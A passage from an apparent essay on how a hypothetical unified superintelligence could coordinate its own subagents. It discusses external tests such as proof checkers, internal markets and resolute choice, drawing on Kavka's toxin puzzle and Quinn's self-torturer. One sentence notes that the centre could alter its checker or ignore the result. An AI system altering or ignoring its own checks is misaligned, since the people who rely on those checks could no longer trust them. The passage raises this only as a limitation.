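External tests are more useful for discovering what works than for keeping promises. For example, a proof checker is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If a subagent with an unpopular approach produces a valid proof, the centre gets evidence that doesn't depend on its opinion of the approach. The 20 dissenters among the 100 copies could have shown that they were right before the centre deleted most of them. Physical experiments can also provide this kind of evidence, though usually more slowly.

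Copies with a shared goal and good external tests might therefore get many of the benefits of competition without rewards or binding promises. This seems to me the most promising way for a unified superintelligence to compare ideas, at least in fields where such tests exist.

But a proof checker can't show whether a theorem was worth proving, or whether its formal statement matches what the centre meant. Many large decisions, such as how to invest over the next century, have no quick test. Branwen's argument for outside competition is strongest in those cases. The centre would also normally run the checker itself, and if it could alter the program or ignore the result, the test would no longer be external.

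In Miller and Drexler's market, people outside the system would often judge the results and pay for them. If one owner has all the programs and machines and is also the only customer, money circulates only inside the system. Prices can still show whether memory is scarce, but not whether the owner wants the wrong things.

### A centre that keeps to its plans

The centre might also keep its promises even if nothing forces it to. *Two Fallacies* argues that economists shouldn't assume that a central bank will give in to the temptation to inflate just because nothing binds it. Some philosophers go further and argue that sticking to a good plan can be rational even when breaking it would bring a better result at the time.

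The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains their view with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would receive the money in the morning, so by the afternoon you would have no reason to drink the toxin. Since you know this in advance, it's hard to form the intention and win the money.

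David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that you should drink the toxin. They think people should use whichever way of making decisions serves their aims best overall, and someone who sticks to a well-chosen plan gets the million. McClennen called sticking to such a plan resolute choice.

A promise to a subagent has a similar structure. The centre benefits when the subagent expects a reward, but has nothing more to gain from that work when the reward comes due. A resolute centre would give the reward anyway. Kydland and Prescott argued that time inconsistency arises because nothing makes later policymakers consider how expectations of their policy affected earlier decisions. Resoluteness could make the centre do so. It could also resolve the dilemma, because the centre could keep the power to revoke independence and choose not to use it.

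This might be easier for a superintelligence than for a company. Google, for example, changed chief executives between buying Slide and closing it. A single AI system might keep the same way of making decisions for much longer.

However, philosophers disagree about whether drinking the toxin is rational, and some treat the theory's conclusion that it is as a reason to reject the theory. The subagents would also have to know that the centre was resolute. Kavka's billionaire can somehow tell what you intend, but a subagent may not be able to read the intentions of a far more capable system.

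Selective intervention is also an unusually hard plan to stick to because it allows exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman thinks rational people should generally keep to a plan unless there is a problem with it. A centre might find a problem with its plan whenever an intervention looked useful.

The harm from each exception could be too small to notice. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined someone who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week the wearer can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but can never permanently go back. Each increase in current is too small to feel, so taking the money always seems worthwhile, and the wearer ends up in terrible pain. Similarly, a centre that judged each intervention separately could make a thousand exceptions that each seemed sensible and end up with no independent subagents.

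Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that an agent can avoid this kind of outcome without choosing an exact stopping point in advance, as long as it passes up the tempting option often enough. A centre might preserve much of its subagents' independence this way. But the subagents would find such a centre harder to predict than one that followed a fixed rule, and their effort depends on what they expect it to do.
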